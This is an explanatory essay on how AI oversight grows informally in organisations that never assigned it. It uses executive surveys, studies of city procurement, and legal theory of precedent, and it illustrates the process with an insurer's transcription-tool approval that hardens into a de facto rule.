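# How informal AI oversight builds up inside organisations that never assigned it

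## What it means to oversee AI without a mandate, and how common it is

People oversee AI informally when they approve, refuse, restrict or check uses of AI in their organisation although nobody gave them that job. It can start with a single question. Suppose a recruiter at an insurance company wants to try an AI tool that transcribes and summarises job interviews. She does not know whom to ask, so she writes to the colleague in IT security who set up her laptop. He reads the supplier's terms over lunch and finds nothing alarming. He replies that her team may use the tool as long as nobody records what candidates say about their health, and the team starts using it on Monday.

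That exchange is a small act of AI governance, the arrangements by which an organisation decides which uses of AI it allows, on what conditions, and who answers for the results. Some companies have a committee for this, with minutes and a budget, but at the insurer one man handles it by email.

What he lacks is a mandate, an explicit assignment of a task to a person or a body. A full mandate has four parts:

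- **Scope:** which tools, departments and kinds of question the task covers.
- **Authority:** the power to decide, including the power to say no and have it stick.
- **Duty:** an obligation to act, so that ignoring a request counts as a failure.
- **Means:** the time, skill, money and information that the task needs.

The security analyst has none of them. Nobody has told him whether recruitment tools are part of his job. If the head of recruitment disregards his condition about health, he has no authority to insist on it. His job description did not require him to read the message. The only resource he had was a lunch break.

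People can also hold some of the parts without the others. Security chiefs often complain that they have duty without authority. IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) describes security teams that became responsible for AI decisions they had not made, because companies brought in the tools before anyone had built the policies and controls. Experts in TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) say that whoever takes the blame for AI incidents needs enough power to prevent them.

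Informal oversight is oversight without a mandate, and one email can contain both informal and mandated oversight. The analyst may well have a mandate to judge whether software is secure, which would cover his view of the supplier's terms. It would not cover the condition he set about candidates' health, or an opinion on whether the summaries treat candidates fairly. He probably did not notice that he had gone beyond his mandate, and the recruiter had no reason to notice either.

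Over the next few months, two more departments ask him about transcription tools and get the same condition. A team leader tells a new recruit that "we don't record health information". The company now has a de facto rule, which people follow and expect others to follow, although no authorised body ever adopted it. The rule may be a good one, and a privacy lawyer might have written something similar. But nobody with the authority to adopt it has looked at it, and an employee who thinks it is wrong has nobody to appeal to.

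### Three situations that are easy to confuse

An organisation without working AI governance can be in quite different conditions, and the insurer's recruiter would have a different experience in each.

In the first case, there is no oversight. She asks nobody, or asks and gets no answer, and her team uses the tool anyway. Security specialists call this shadow AI, meaning the use of AI tools at work that the organisation has not approved or does not know about.

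The analyst provides oversight without a mandate. He looks at the request, perhaps carefully, but the company never decided that he should.

A mandate can also exist only on paper. The insurer has a policy that names an AI committee, but the committee last met in the spring or can only give advice. In *Governing at Machine Speed*, Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026) argue that where security, legal, compliance, personnel and business departments each own a piece of AI governance, none of them owns enforcement, and committees can recommend but never enforce. They cite a survey by the compliance assessor Schellman in which 42% of organisations placed authority over AI governance in a single role, typically the chief information officer, and add that the person in that role often cannot halt a deployment. Their paper proposes software to enforce AI policies automatically, so they have a reason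 to stress how badly people enforce them, but their distinction between a documented policy and an enforced one is sound.

Informal oversight can easily exist even when a committee has a mandate on paper. If the committee with the mandate does not answer, the recruiter will write to the analyst instead.

These cases are hard to count because the usual survey questions, such as whether a company has an AI policy or an accountable executive, don't show whether anyone oversees AI in practice. Companies that answer "no" include those where nobody looks at AI requests and those where an analyst looks at every one, while those that answer "yes" may have a working mandate or just a committee that never meets.

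### How often nobody clearly owns AI governance

The most direct figures on ownership come from IANS, which sells security research and advice, and Artico Search, an executive search firm. Their 2026 report on how companies organise their security departments draws on more than 1,400 chief information security officers (CISOs) and security staff, but only the CISOs answered the questions on AI. Hinton (2026), in *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance*, puts their number at 514. Between 15% and 19% of them, depending on the size of the company, said that no single executive is accountable for AI governance. Infosecurity Magazine's *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations* gives nearly the same range, 14% to 19%. Both ranges amount to roughly 70 to 100 of the CISOs who answered.

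The share without an owner hardly changes with company size. The identity of the owner does:

| Annual revenue | CISOs who answered | Most common owner of AI governance | Companies where the CISO owns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 249 | CISO (26%) | 26% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 192 | Chief information officer (38%) | 11% |
| $10 billion or more | 73 | Chief AI officer or head of AI (22%) | 7% |

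In smaller companies, the job usually seems to go to whoever already looks after security, and the insurer's recruiter also sent her question to security. The bottom row needs more caution because it covers 73 respondents. Its 22% is about 16 people, and the 18% who named the chief information officer are about 13, a difference of three answers. No title reaches 40% anywhere in the table, so an employee who changes companies cannot guess from the organisation chart who decides about AI.

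Hinton reports that 65% of companies with $10 billion or more in revenue have assigned a head of AI security, mostly by adding the role to someone's existing job. That person is responsible for the security risks of AI, which is a narrower role than deciding what the company should use AI for, so the new title does not settle who oversees AI. Boards have done less. A fully working board committee on AI ethics or responsible AI exists at 21% of these largest companies and 9% of the smaller ones, and between 43% and 48% of companies plan none.

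An organisation where "no single executive is accountable" may also have given a committee a proper mandate, and some of the 15% to 19% may have done so. Conversely, a CISO who names an accountable executive hasn't told the researchers what authority or means that executive has.

Pearl Meyer, a firm that advises on executive pay and leadership, polled a wider range of leaders. Its first poll of the year, *While AI Is Advancing, Leadership Systems Are Not* (2026), was published in April and had 108 completed responses from directors, top executives (the "C-suite") and managers below them. Among directors, 90% placed AI with the C-suite or the level just beneath it. C-suite respondents were divided: 32% chose the C-suite, 22% the level beneath, 27% business unit leaders, and 17% the heads of functions such as finance, personnel and law.

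Press coverage presented this as a dispute over ownership. Gerut (2026), in *Boards say the C-suite owns AI strategy. The C-suite doesn’t agree*, reads the answers as views on who is accountable for AI, but the poll asked at which level of leadership managing AI "right now" requires the most attention and capability. A respondent could think that business units need to pay the most attention and still consider the chief executive accountable. Only 11 directors took part, so the 90% represents ten people. The poll does show that senior people in and around the same kind of company have different views of where the work on AI is done. Peter Thies, who co-authored the poll, told Gerut that top executives worry little about who owns AI because so many of them have something to do with it. That is a fair description of how large companies work, but a task shared in this way can end up with no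 owner.

Pearl Meyer's next survey, *AI Execution Puts Executive Confidence to the Test* (2026), did ask about ownership. Of the 116 people who answered in May and June, 48% said that their organisation consistently has clear executive ownership of AI decisions. Among C-suite leaders, who would be the owners themselves, 34% said so, compared with 53% of directors and 57% of managers below the C-suite. The groups are small (35 C-suite leaders and 19 directors answered another of the AI questions), and the gap could shrink in a larger sample. But its direction makes sense, because executives know which decisions they and their colleagues have left open, while managers further down may assume that someone more senior is dealing with them.

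About half of Pearl Meyer's respondents lack clear ownership, yet fewer than one in five CISOs report that no single executive is accountable. The two surveys asked different people, but the difference in wording probably matters more. A company can have an accountable executive and still lack "consistently clear" ownership because colleagues do not know about her, bypass her, or find that she has no power to decide. Part of the gap may therefore come from companies where the executive's mandate exists only on paper, though neither survey can confirm this.

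IBM publishes a yearly study of the cost of data breaches, with fieldwork by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. The latest edition covers 602 organisations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026, of which 68% had no AI governance policy in place (IBM, 2026). In the previous year's edition, 63% of organisations either had no policy or were still developing one (IBM, 2025).

ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) breaks the 68% down into 35% of the organisations that had no policy and 33% that were still working on one. A year earlier the two shares were 41% and 22%, so fewer organisations now had nothing, but the share with a policy in place had also fallen, from 37% to 32%. Writers who quote only the total tend to lose this detail. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi report that 68% had no policy "at all", which nearly doubles the true share, and Security Management's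 *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) describes the 68% as lacking AI governance, not just a finished policy. An organisation halfway through drafting a policy probably has somebody answering questions about AI in the meantime, if only the people writing the draft.

IBM's sample also rules out any general claim. Every organisation in it had suffered a breach. Organisations with weak controls may be more likely to suffer one, which would push the share without a policy up. On the other hand, Ponemon's researchers picked organisations by judgement, and by their own account the selection leans towards those with mature security programmes, which would push it down. Nobody has measured either effect. Each year's sample is new as well, so the rise from 63% to 68% does not mean that any particular company abandoned a policy. (IBM also sells security products of the kind that the study favours, as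 ComplexDiscovery notes.)

### What people do when there is no owner

These surveys don't cover what happens to an email like the recruiter's. In all of them, the insurer would appear as a company with no accountable executive, no clear ownership and no policy. A company whose recruiter asked nobody and uploaded the interviews the same afternoon would look identical. The difference matters considerably to the candidates, because only the insurer has a careful analyst and a rule about health information.

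Two of IBM's figures might give a first rough count of something near informal oversight, but only if both are percentages of the whole sample. Alongside the 32% with a policy in place, ComplexDiscovery reports that 38% had strict approval processes for AI deployments, down from 45%. In that case, at least 6% of the organisations were approving AI without a finished policy, though an approval process can rest on a mandate without any policy document. But the 38% may count only organisations that already had a policy. In 2025 IBM reported its figure for regular audits of unapproved AI, 34%, as a share of those organisations, and the approvals figure comes from the same list of controls. If so, the 38% amounts to about 12% of the whole sample, and the figures don't show that any organisation was approving AI without a policy.

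The count of shadow AI has a similar weakness. ComplexDiscovery reports that 43% of the breached organisations had a security incident involving shadow AI, up from 20%. That is decent evidence that a good deal of AI use escapes every check, at least among organisations that suffer breaches. But the analyst at the insurer said yes to the recruiter's tool, and nobody ever settled whether his reply counts as the company's approval. Two honest respondents there could therefore disagree about whether the tool is shadow AI.

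Directors, chief executives and security chiefs answered most of the questionnaires, and they are far removed from the questions staff send about AI. The largest of the leadership surveys, BCG's *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026), reached 625 chief executives and directors. In it, 47% of the chief executives said that they head AI implementation themselves, and 39% of the directors said the same of their chief executive. Heading implementation means getting the company to use AI, which doesn't settle whether a recruiter may upload an interview. Brad Jayne, who co-wrote Pearl Meyer's April poll, told Gerut that leaders often simply tell staff to start using AI, without saying that they themselves are unsure where to use it. Staff who get that message have to take their questions to somebody.

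Clear ownership of AI governance is associated with confidence. In a separate survey of 113 CISOs, IANS (2026) found that 74% of those who were optimistic about managing AI risk over the next two years reported clearly defined ownership, compared with 40% of the pessimists. We can't tell from these figures whether clear ownership makes CISOs optimistic or whether well-run companies tend to have both.

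The surveys suggest that a substantial minority of companies have no single accountable executive, that leaders at many more do not find ownership clear, and that most breached organisations have no finished policy. It is unknown how many of them have somebody like the analyst. To find out, a researcher would have to ask employees whom they last consulted about an AI tool, what answer they got, and whether it was that person's job to give it.

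Few researchers have followed informal oversight of AI from start to finish, and the evidence for some of its steps comes from older research on rules, committees and organisations. The process starts when a request reaches a checkpoint, an existing step such as a purchasing, security or privacy review that the organisation set up for some other purpose, and somebody there answers it. Colleagues treat the answer as a precedent and decide similar cases the same way, and with repetition it becomes a de facto rule. The people who gave the early answers keep receiving the questions and become reviewers by habit. People add rules when something goes wrong and seldom remove them, so the rules grow by accretion, in small additions with no overall plan. Some organisations eventually write the practice down and assign it to a named person or body.

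## The existing checks that AI requests pass through first

The insurer's recruiter wrote to IT security because that team already examined software. Most organisations had purchasing, security and privacy checkpoints long before anyone there wanted to use AI, and universities and hospitals also have ethics boards for research on people. A request to use AI tends to resemble something the staff at one of these checkpoints already handle, so they are the first to answer it.

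In *The CISO's new privacy mandate in enterprise AI governance*, Gu, who heads information security in China for the consumer health company Haleon, writes that AI seldom enters a company through a well-designed process. A commercial team there might ask whether a tool can summarise customer feedback, or lawyers might ask whether one can speed up contract review. Very soon, somebody has to decide what data employees may put into the tool.

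The most detailed evidence on how older checks handle AI comes from American city governments. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They also read the cities' purchasing handbooks, contract templates and AI policies where they could get them. The interviewees, most of whom worked in IT or innovation departments, described a typical purchase of an AI system and stressed that AI had to go through all of their city's existing purchasing procedures.

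The researchers found the cities through their own contacts, and ten of the 19 interviewees worked in cities of more than 500,000 people, so the study provides little evidence about small towns. The researchers did not interview suppliers or residents. Readers can learn from the 19 interviews which routes a request may take, but not how many requests take each one.

### Purchasing review

Purchasing staff get involved when somebody wants to spend the organisation's money. For a large purchase, a city typically publishes a request for proposals, which sets out what it needs, and suppliers compete for the contract. Liz (interviewees chose their own pseudonyms) showed the researchers how her city had scored an earlier IT purchase. Ten employees each gave every supplier 1 to 15 points on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then met to pick three for a live demonstration.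 Once a city has chosen a winner, it negotiates the contract, which in some cities the council has to approve.

A city can turn down an AI system before it signs the contract, and four interviewees described doing so because of the price. But the standard process doesn't prompt staff to find out how often a system is wrong or who is harmed when it is. One participant's team never discussed with a chatbot's supplier the risk that it would give false information. Suppliers often didn't mention such risks unless the city asked. Cities also had difficulty trying systems first, because they usually had to sign the contract before they could use them. Several employees later regretted the terms they had agreed to.

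Cities can add questions about AI to this process. Some took theirs from a factsheet by the GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments that shares templates. Suppliers use the factsheet to report what data they trained a system on and how they tested it. The answers can be hard to use. Jennifer, who manages a large city's privacy programme, said her department asked suppliers for their R-squared value, a measure of how closely a model's predictions fit the data, but had no way to tell whether the number was good.

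Zick, Kortz and colleagues (2024) found the same difficulty in *AI Procurement Checklists*. They examined two AI purchasing checklists, one from the Canadian government and one from the World Economic Forum, and discussed them with officials in Canada, Brazil and Singapore who had experience with them. In one of their examples, a system that predicts who will reoffend is equally accurate for Black and white people, but it still discriminates if its errors overstate the risk for Black people and understate it for white people. A purchasing officer with no training in statistics could easily take the equal accuracy as proof of fairness, and probably wouldn't think to ask which way the errors go.

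### Purchases that skip the full process

City employees can usually buy cheap things without asking anyone. Each city sets a cost threshold below which staff can skip the full purchasing process, often by using a government payment card. Olivia, a director of procurement, said the thresholds "triage risk" by dollar value, so that the city examines its most expensive purchases most closely. This works reasonably well for office furniture but badly for AI, because a free tool can handle very sensitive information.

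Hugo, a chief information officer, was enthusiastic about a generative AI pilot that had cost his city $5. Adrian, an IT director in another interview, was more worried. He recalled an employee who had used a free transcription tool, like the one the insurer's recruiter wanted, without properly arranging for people to consent to having their data collected. The supplier could have received residents' information or confidential government business and used it to improve its models. Adrian's department often learned about purchases below the threshold only after somebody had made them.

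Pilot projects are especially likely to cost too little for a full review, because they are small by design. Zick and colleagues spoke to staff in a city that had started a parking study in a historically over-policed neighbourhood. A supplier recorded the parking with cameras and analysed the footage with AI. The study covered a single square, so its price stayed below the threshold for the full purchasing process, although price does not measure how the people in that square might feel about the cameras.

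Cities also buy through contracts that another government has already negotiated, a practice known as piggybacking. The buyer skips the competition between suppliers and often the negotiation as well. This undercuts one of the main reforms the cities were attempting. Several were drafting contract terms for AI, such as requiring suppliers to have a plan for AI incidents and to fix them, but a city that piggybacks often accepts the existing contract without those terms.

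Organisations receive some AI as gifts from universities, foundations or companies. Johnson and colleagues mention that Palantir, a data analysis company, donated its predictive policing technology to New Orleans. Purchasing rules may not cover gifts, although practice varies. In Mari's city, staff send anything that involves a company through a central review, and even a donation needs a contract and a description of the work. In other cities, an employee can start using a free tool without telling anybody.

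Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most of their AI by these routes, outside a formal competition. The interviews make that plausible, but the researchers did not count the tools, and in some of the cities nobody could have counted them. One employee believed the city had never bought anything related to AI, while colleagues said it had.

AI that an organisation builds itself never reaches purchasing staff. Five of the seven American cities couldn't build their own, so this gap mattered less to them. But a government attorney in Brazil told Zick and colleagues that public bodies there develop most of their AI in-house, which had been a significant obstacle to using the World Economic Forum's checklist.

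### IT security review

In many of Johnson's cities, IT review was the only check on the AI they bought. Jennifer's city required every employee to open a ticket, a logged request to the IT department, before buying new software. Adrian's city had traditionally given departments such as the police and the schools a lot of autonomy, and they could buy technology without consulting IT. His review was therefore optional and reached only the people who wanted advice.

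IT reviewers typically asked whether the software was secure, easy to use, simple to set up and compatible with the city's other systems. Where the review was mandatory, they could hold up a purchase on those grounds. But they usually assumed that the supplier had programmed the software correctly and that it would therefore do its job. They did not typically ask whether the system worked for its intended purpose, or whether its training data resembled the city's own data.

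The assumption is reasonable for a payroll program. But an AI model can run without a fault and still give wrong answers when it is used on cases that differ from its training examples. A transcription tool trained mostly on clear studio speech could pass the insurer's security review and then garble the answers of candidates with strong accents. The recruiter would then have an inaccurate record of the interview, even though the analyst had done his job properly.

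### Privacy review and the teams that inherited AI

Privacy staff review projects that use personal data. They ask what data the organisation collects and why, how long the organisation keeps it, and who receives it. Their power to block a project varies. Under EU data protection law, for example, a data protection officer advises on the assessment of a risky project, but the organisation decides whether to go ahead.

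Privacy review comes closest of the older checks to addressing the usual worries about AI. Troester-Falk points out in *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk* that privacy professionals were examining secondary uses of data and discriminatory effects long before anyone spoke of AI governance. She gives deletion as an example of what a standard privacy form may miss. A privacy officer knows how to check that a supplier will delete somebody's data on request. But if the supplier has already trained a model on the data, it may have to retrain the model to remove what the model learned, and many suppliers have no practical way to do that.

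Privacy staff would have little reason to look at a system that uses no personal data. Snow plough routing was one of the uses of AI that came up in Johnson's interviews. A bad routing system could leave the same neighbourhoods snowed in every winter without raising any privacy questions.

A city's existing privacy programme affected what its staff asked about AI. Cities with such programmes often assigned AI work to their privacy staff. Kai, a privacy specialist, said that her organisation's "privacy lens" had led her to ask suppliers how they put together their training data and whether people had consented. Employees in cities without privacy or surveillance policies spoke much more favourably about AI for policing and "smart city" projects. The programmes may not explain the whole difference, because cities that worry about surveillance may be quicker both to set up a privacy programme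 and to question AI.

Companies have also added AI governance to the work of their privacy staff. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) surveys privacy staff around the world every year. *Privacy Governance Report 2024* (Jones, Kanthasamy and colleagues, 2024) found that 80% of respondents had taken on duties beyond privacy, and that 68% of this group, or about 55% of all respondents, had taken on AI governance. Troester-Falk cites a later IAPP salary survey for the claim that 68% of all privacy professionals now have AI duties. This could be a real increase, or somebody may have repeated the older figure without mentioning that it covered only respondents with duties beyond privacy.

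Having some AI duties is much more common than being in charge of AI. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025) used the same 2024 survey, with more than 670 respondents, to find which department had the main responsibility. Privacy and legal departments each led at 22% of organisations, IT at 17% and security at 5%. AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?* cites IAPP research but puts the share for privacy at 67%. That number appears to come from a different result in the report, which is that 67% of respondents were confident their organisation could comply with the EU's AI Act where privacy led.

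Ashley Casovan, who runs the IAPP's AI Governance Center, told AdExchanger that surveying privacy professionals introduces "a little bias", but the bias may be larger than that. In the IANS figures that Hinton reported, security chiefs at smaller companies named themselves as the owner of AI governance 26% of the time, compared with 5% for security departments in the IAPP's survey. The two surveys asked different questions of different companies, but people may also be most aware of the AI work that reaches their own department. A third survey, by the network equipment maker Cisco, supports both accounts. According to Help Net Security's *AI's appetite for data is testing enterprise guardrails* (2026), it found that privacy teams now oversee uses of AI, while responsibility for governing AI often lies with IT or security.

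Two case studies in the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* describe privacy teams that took on AI oversight in different ways. IBM assigned its Chief Privacy Office to make sure that the company develops and uses AI responsibly. The office adapted its system for tracking privacy assessments to cover AI, and eventually became the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology. At Randstad, a recruitment company, the legal and data protection department was the first to notice, in 2018, that more advanced AI might cause legal problems. It brought in the IT department, and together they wrote a first set of AI principles in 2019. Legal and data protection staff still run AI governance there.

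IBM's privacy office was assigned AI oversight, while Randstad's lawyers took it on because they saw the issue first. Sentinella and colleagues found that many companies in their case studies had relied on privacy or legal staff to build an AI programme, and that those staff then inherited responsibility for it. These are large companies willing to describe their programmes in public. Troester-Falk writes about less tidy cases, in which privacy teams absorb technical work that isn't theirs because nobody else has claimed it and management wants an answer.

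### Research ethics review

Ethics boards have more power to refuse than most of these reviewers, but they see very little of the AI that organisations use. In the United States, most federally funded research on people cannot start without approval from an institutional review board, and many universities extend this requirement to their other research. The federal regulations, known as the Common Rule, apply to systematic investigations that are designed to produce general knowledge and involve living people or identifiable information about them. The board asks about risks to the participants, their consent and the confidentiality of their data, and it can demand changes or refuse approval.

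An insurer that tries out a transcription tool to get better interview notes isn't doing the kind of research that needs a review board's approval. Johnson and colleagues had to get a university board's approval to interview 19 city employees about AI, but the cities wouldn't normally need it to use the AI on their residents.

The boards also miss some of the risks of AI research. If a team trains a model on records without names or other identifying details, the Common Rule may not apply. Where it does apply, boards are not supposed to count the long-range effects of using the results, such as effects on public policy, as research risks. A board can therefore protect the patients whose scans train a diagnostic model without considering the patients doctors will later use it to diagnose.

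### AI features that existing suppliers add

People can also get AI without asking for it. Zick and colleagues describe a welfare agency that bought a case management system to help staff evaluate claims. The system used AI to set the order in which caseworkers saw the claims, which could affect the outcome. Nobody had considered AI when the purchase began, so the special provisions for buying AI never applied, and the purchasing process had no later step at which staff could apply them.

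The agency was buying something new, but suppliers also add AI to software that their customers have used for years. Casovan told AdExchanger that a system update might suddenly give an organisation an AI chatbot. Nobody submits a request, and the customer's existing approval still stands, though the purchasing and security reviews may have taken place years before the update.

Six of Johnson's 19 interviewees had struggled to switch off AI features in software their cities depended on, such as new productivity tools in office programs. Two said suppliers had refused to let the city opt out. One city stopped paying for Zoom because staff were uncomfortable with its AI notetaker, but a city can only cancel a service it can do without.

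### What a separate AI review can catch

Three of the seven cities had set up an AI review outside the formal purchasing process. An employee who wanted an AI tool filled in a form or opened a ticket, and trained IT staff or a committee assessed the risks and could then ask the supplier for changes. Some cities attached further conditions to high-risk systems, such as rules for their use, public reporting and regular monitoring. Because the review did not depend on a call for bids, cities could also require it for free and cheap tools.

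AI review still depended on existing purchasing processes. Hana's city built its review into a long-standing online purchasing system, and she was fairly confident that any AI system would show up there. Most of the other cities lacked such a central system. Their IT staff joined a purchase only after somebody had started a formal solicitation, so even a good AI review could miss anything bought another way.

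The number of AI tools that get reviewed depends on what triggers a review. Suppose a city has 60 AI tools. It bought 15 through full solicitations, 10 through borrowed contracts and 20 as small purchases, and existing suppliers added the other 15 as new features. Reviewing only full solicitations would cover 15 tools, while making staff open a ticket for every new purchase would cover 45 but still miss the features that suppliers added.

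| How the tool arrived | Tools | Reviewed if the check covers full solicitations | Reviewed if every new purchase needs a ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solicitation | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Borrowed contract | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Small purchase | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Feature added by an existing supplier | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **60** | **15 (25%)** | **45 (75%)** |

The ticket triples the number of tools that somebody looks at, without adding any questions to the form. The 75% figure holds only if everyone complies. If staff skipped the ticket for half of the small purchases, reviewers would see 35 tools, or 58%. Even with full compliance, they would miss the 15 added features, because nobody bought them. To catch those, the city would need another trigger, such as a new review at each contract renewal or a requirement that suppliers announce new AI features. It would have trouble imposing that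 requirement under the 10 contracts it borrowed.

These percentages measure how many tools a check covers, not how much risk. If the 15 tools from full solicitations include the city's most consequential systems, a check that covers 25% of the tools could cover far more than 25% of the risk. Cost thresholds are based on the assumption that more expensive tools carry more risk, and the parking study shows how that assumption can be wrong.

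### Why organisations rely on borrowed checks anyway

An organisation that starts to worry about AI already has a purchasing department. Staff know its forms, expect to wait for an answer, and have to go through it when a purchase needs a signature. A new AI committee would first have to persuade people to consult it. Officials in expert AI units told Zick and colleagues that they struggled to get government agencies to ask for help with purchases, even though the units tried to be approachable.

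Purchasing and IT staff can sometimes stop a deal as well. Rebecca, who oversaw data and analytics in a medium-sized city, asked a supplier for basic information about how well its model performed. The supplier replied that this was proprietary. The city council's policy made AI review a required step in purchasing, so Rebecca could refuse the deal on the city's behalf, and she did. Reviewers in other cities asked similar questions and got similarly poor answers, but they had no power to refuse, and many of the purchases went ahead.

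Rebecca's council had extended an existing power to cover AI. Without such a decision, a reviewer who blocks a tool because it might be biased is in no stronger a position than the insurer's analyst who set a condition about health information.

The existing checks are also staffed only for their original work. Help Net Security's *AI adoption brings new security headaches for already stretched CISOs* (2026) cites a survey by Proofpoint, which sells security products, that found 79% of security chiefs are expected to manage AI risks without a matching increase in resources or expertise. Privacy teams are under similar pressure. In the 2026 privacy survey by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, 22% of respondents expected their budget to grow over the next year and half expected it to shrink.

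The existing checks also bring their old weaknesses to AI requests. In *AI governance*, Wallace, now director of data and AI governance at the software company Adobe, recalls spending nearly ten years begging colleagues at a large technology company to label their data properly. Wallace argues that AI exposes gaps that were always there. A reviewer deciding whether an AI tool may use a dataset needs to know what the dataset contains. If an engineer saved it under a meaningless name, adding a question about AI to the form won't help her find that out.

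City reviewers coped by sorting requests. One told Johnson and colleagues that with "very limited capacity and resources" they had to decide which systems needed a thorough review and which needed only a quick look. Another promised to approve anything low-risk by the next day. Some cities had begun to write standard questions for this sorting, while in others reviewers still assessed systems informally, case by case.

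## How one approval becomes a rule

A reviewer who assesses AI tools case by case can answer a similar request most quickly by repeating the last answer. At the insurer, the recruiter kept the analyst's email about her transcription tool. She forwarded it to a friend in the claims department who wanted a similar tool for phone calls, and the friend attached it to her own request. The analyst thought a claims call was much like a job interview, so he approved the tool on the same condition. When a team leader later told the new recruit that "we don't record health information", the recruit had never seen the email or heard of the analyst.

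How widely and accurately people pass on an answer depends a lot on whether and how it was recorded. An email preserves the answer but often omits the facts the reviewer had in mind. A ticket usually preserves the question as well, but this helps only if someone looks it up. If nobody wrote the answer down, people tend to remember only the outcome ("IT said yes"), and the organisation loses even that when they leave.

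### Telling a rule from a habit

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished rules from habits. If most people in a town go to the cinema on Saturday nights, they share a habit, and nobody criticises a neighbour who stays at home. If men in the town take off their hats in church, they are probably following a rule. Others will criticise a man who keeps his hat on and think the criticism justified, and at least some of them will see taking off one's hat as a standard for everyone, including themselves.

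Suppose a recruiter at the insurer lets the tool record a candidate's remarks about his asthma. If nobody minds, her colleagues only had a habit of leaving health out. If the team leader tells her off and the others think he is right to, they have a rule. Hart's test doesn't require a document or an authorised body, so it works well for de facto rules. (Whether a court would hold the company to such a rule is a separate question.)

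People also criticise reviewers who depart from their own earlier answers. Relias Media's *IRBs Strive to Improve Consistency of Study Protocol Decisions* describes researchers who complain, sometimes heatedly, when an ethics board demands major changes that it did not demand for a similar study by them or a colleague. They treat the board's past decision as a standard it has to meet.

Organisations can have many such rules without writing them down. *Opening Closed Doors* (2018) cites a survey of how 32 research organisations decided what to pay study participants. Rules of thumb existed at 31 of them, but only 12 had written policies, so at least 19 had a rule of thumb and no written policy. Some of these rules of thumb may have been habits in Hart's sense, since the figures don't show whether anyone objected when a researcher paid more.

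### Why a past decision constrains a later one

The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer opened his article "Precedent" (1987) with a child who insists that he shouldn't have to wear short trousers to school, because his older brother was allowed long ones at the same age. As Lawson notes in *The Constitutional Case Against Precedent* (1994), Schauer treated reasoning by precedent as a general social phenomenon, so his analysis applies to offices too.

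Schauer distinguished precedent from experience. In a doctoral thesis examining Schauer's account, Stevens (2016) explains that people who reason from experience repeat an earlier choice because the reasons for it still apply, while those who reason from precedent treat the earlier decision itself as a reason. The insurer's analyst is using his experience if he rereads the supplier's terms and again finds nothing alarming, but he is following a precedent if he thinks "I let recruitment do it, so I can hardly refuse claims".

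Precedent and analogy differ in their effect on a reviewer who has changed his mind. In *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy*, Schauer (2007) stresses that a binding precedent constrains even a decision-maker who disagrees with it. But anyone who finds an analogy unpersuasive can drop it.

Schauer's reasons for accepting such a constraint include fairness to people in similar positions, predictability for those who have to plan, and the effort reviewers save by not reopening every question. These are good reasons, since employees would be frustrated if each request for the same tool got a different answer. But Schauer also argued that if today's decision will constrain later ones, whoever decides first should think about cases that haven't arrived yet. The insurer's analyst, who read the supplier's terms over lunch, didn't know that he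 was also deciding for the claims department.

Individuals usually feel free to change their minds. Grant Lamond's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observes that decision-makers in institutions, by contrast, often treat past decisions as constraints whether or not they think those decisions were correct. An informal reviewer thinks of his email as one colleague's opinion, but the people who forward it take it for the company's position.

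He may also be glad to have an earlier decision to rely on. In *Judicial-Judicial Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent*, posted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Eugene Volokh argues that judges are somewhat reluctant to trust their own moral or practical judgement, so they may defer to the reasoning behind earlier decisions that don't strictly bind them. A security analyst forming a view on job interviews probably has more reason for that reluctance than a judge does.

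### How the description of a case sets its reach

No two cases are identical, so a precedent applies only to cases that somebody describes as the same kind of thing. In Lamond's example, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail, and the court held the manufacturer liable although she had no contract with it. The ginger beer could be described as a beverage, something to consume, an article for human use, or an object that could injure people if the manufacturer was careless. The precedent applies to a faulty heater if the case is about articles for human use, but not if it is about beverages.

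In 1987 Schauer thought that people could usually tell whether a new case was like an earlier one by using the categories their culture gave them. In an example Stevens adapts from Schauer, a restaurant owner throws out a dog and tells a waiter to do the same in future. A week later, a customer arrives with a bird in a cage. If people there think of dogs and birds as pets, the bird has to go. But they may also think of dogs as dirty or dangerous, and then the bird can stay. According to Stevens, Schauer later accepted this difficulty and argued that a precedent gives guidance only if the original decision-maker stated the category.

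Judges write long opinions, and their reasons help later readers choose a category. Judges can also "distinguish" an earlier case, which means declining to follow it because of a relevant difference. The reviewer of an AI tool often has only a one-line email about the earlier approval. If the email omits the facts of that case, the reviewer will find it hard to distinguish the new request from it.

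### Five requests for a transcription tool

Suppose the design team at an engineering consultancy wants to use an AI tool to transcribe its weekly planning meeting. The team leader asks the IT manager, although approving AI tools has never been his job. The IT manager checks that the supplier's terms require it to delete recordings after 30 days and that all six members of the team agree. Then he replies, "Fine to use it for meetings." His reply approves the tool for meetings in general, although he considered only this team's planning meeting.

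Four more requests follow over the next eight months:

| Request | What changed | What somebody checked |
|---|---|---|
| Design team's planning meeting | (first request) | Supplier's terms and the consent of all six people |
| Sales team's internal meetings | Staff discuss clients' prices and contracts | Number of licences |
| Project calls with clients | The tool records people from outside the company | Whether IT had approved the tool before |
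| Automatic recording of every meeting in a department's calendar | Nobody decides meeting by meeting; the supplier now keeps recordings until the customer deletes them | Whether the feature works with the calendar |
| Disciplinary meetings | The person on the recording could lose their job and may not dare to object | Nothing |

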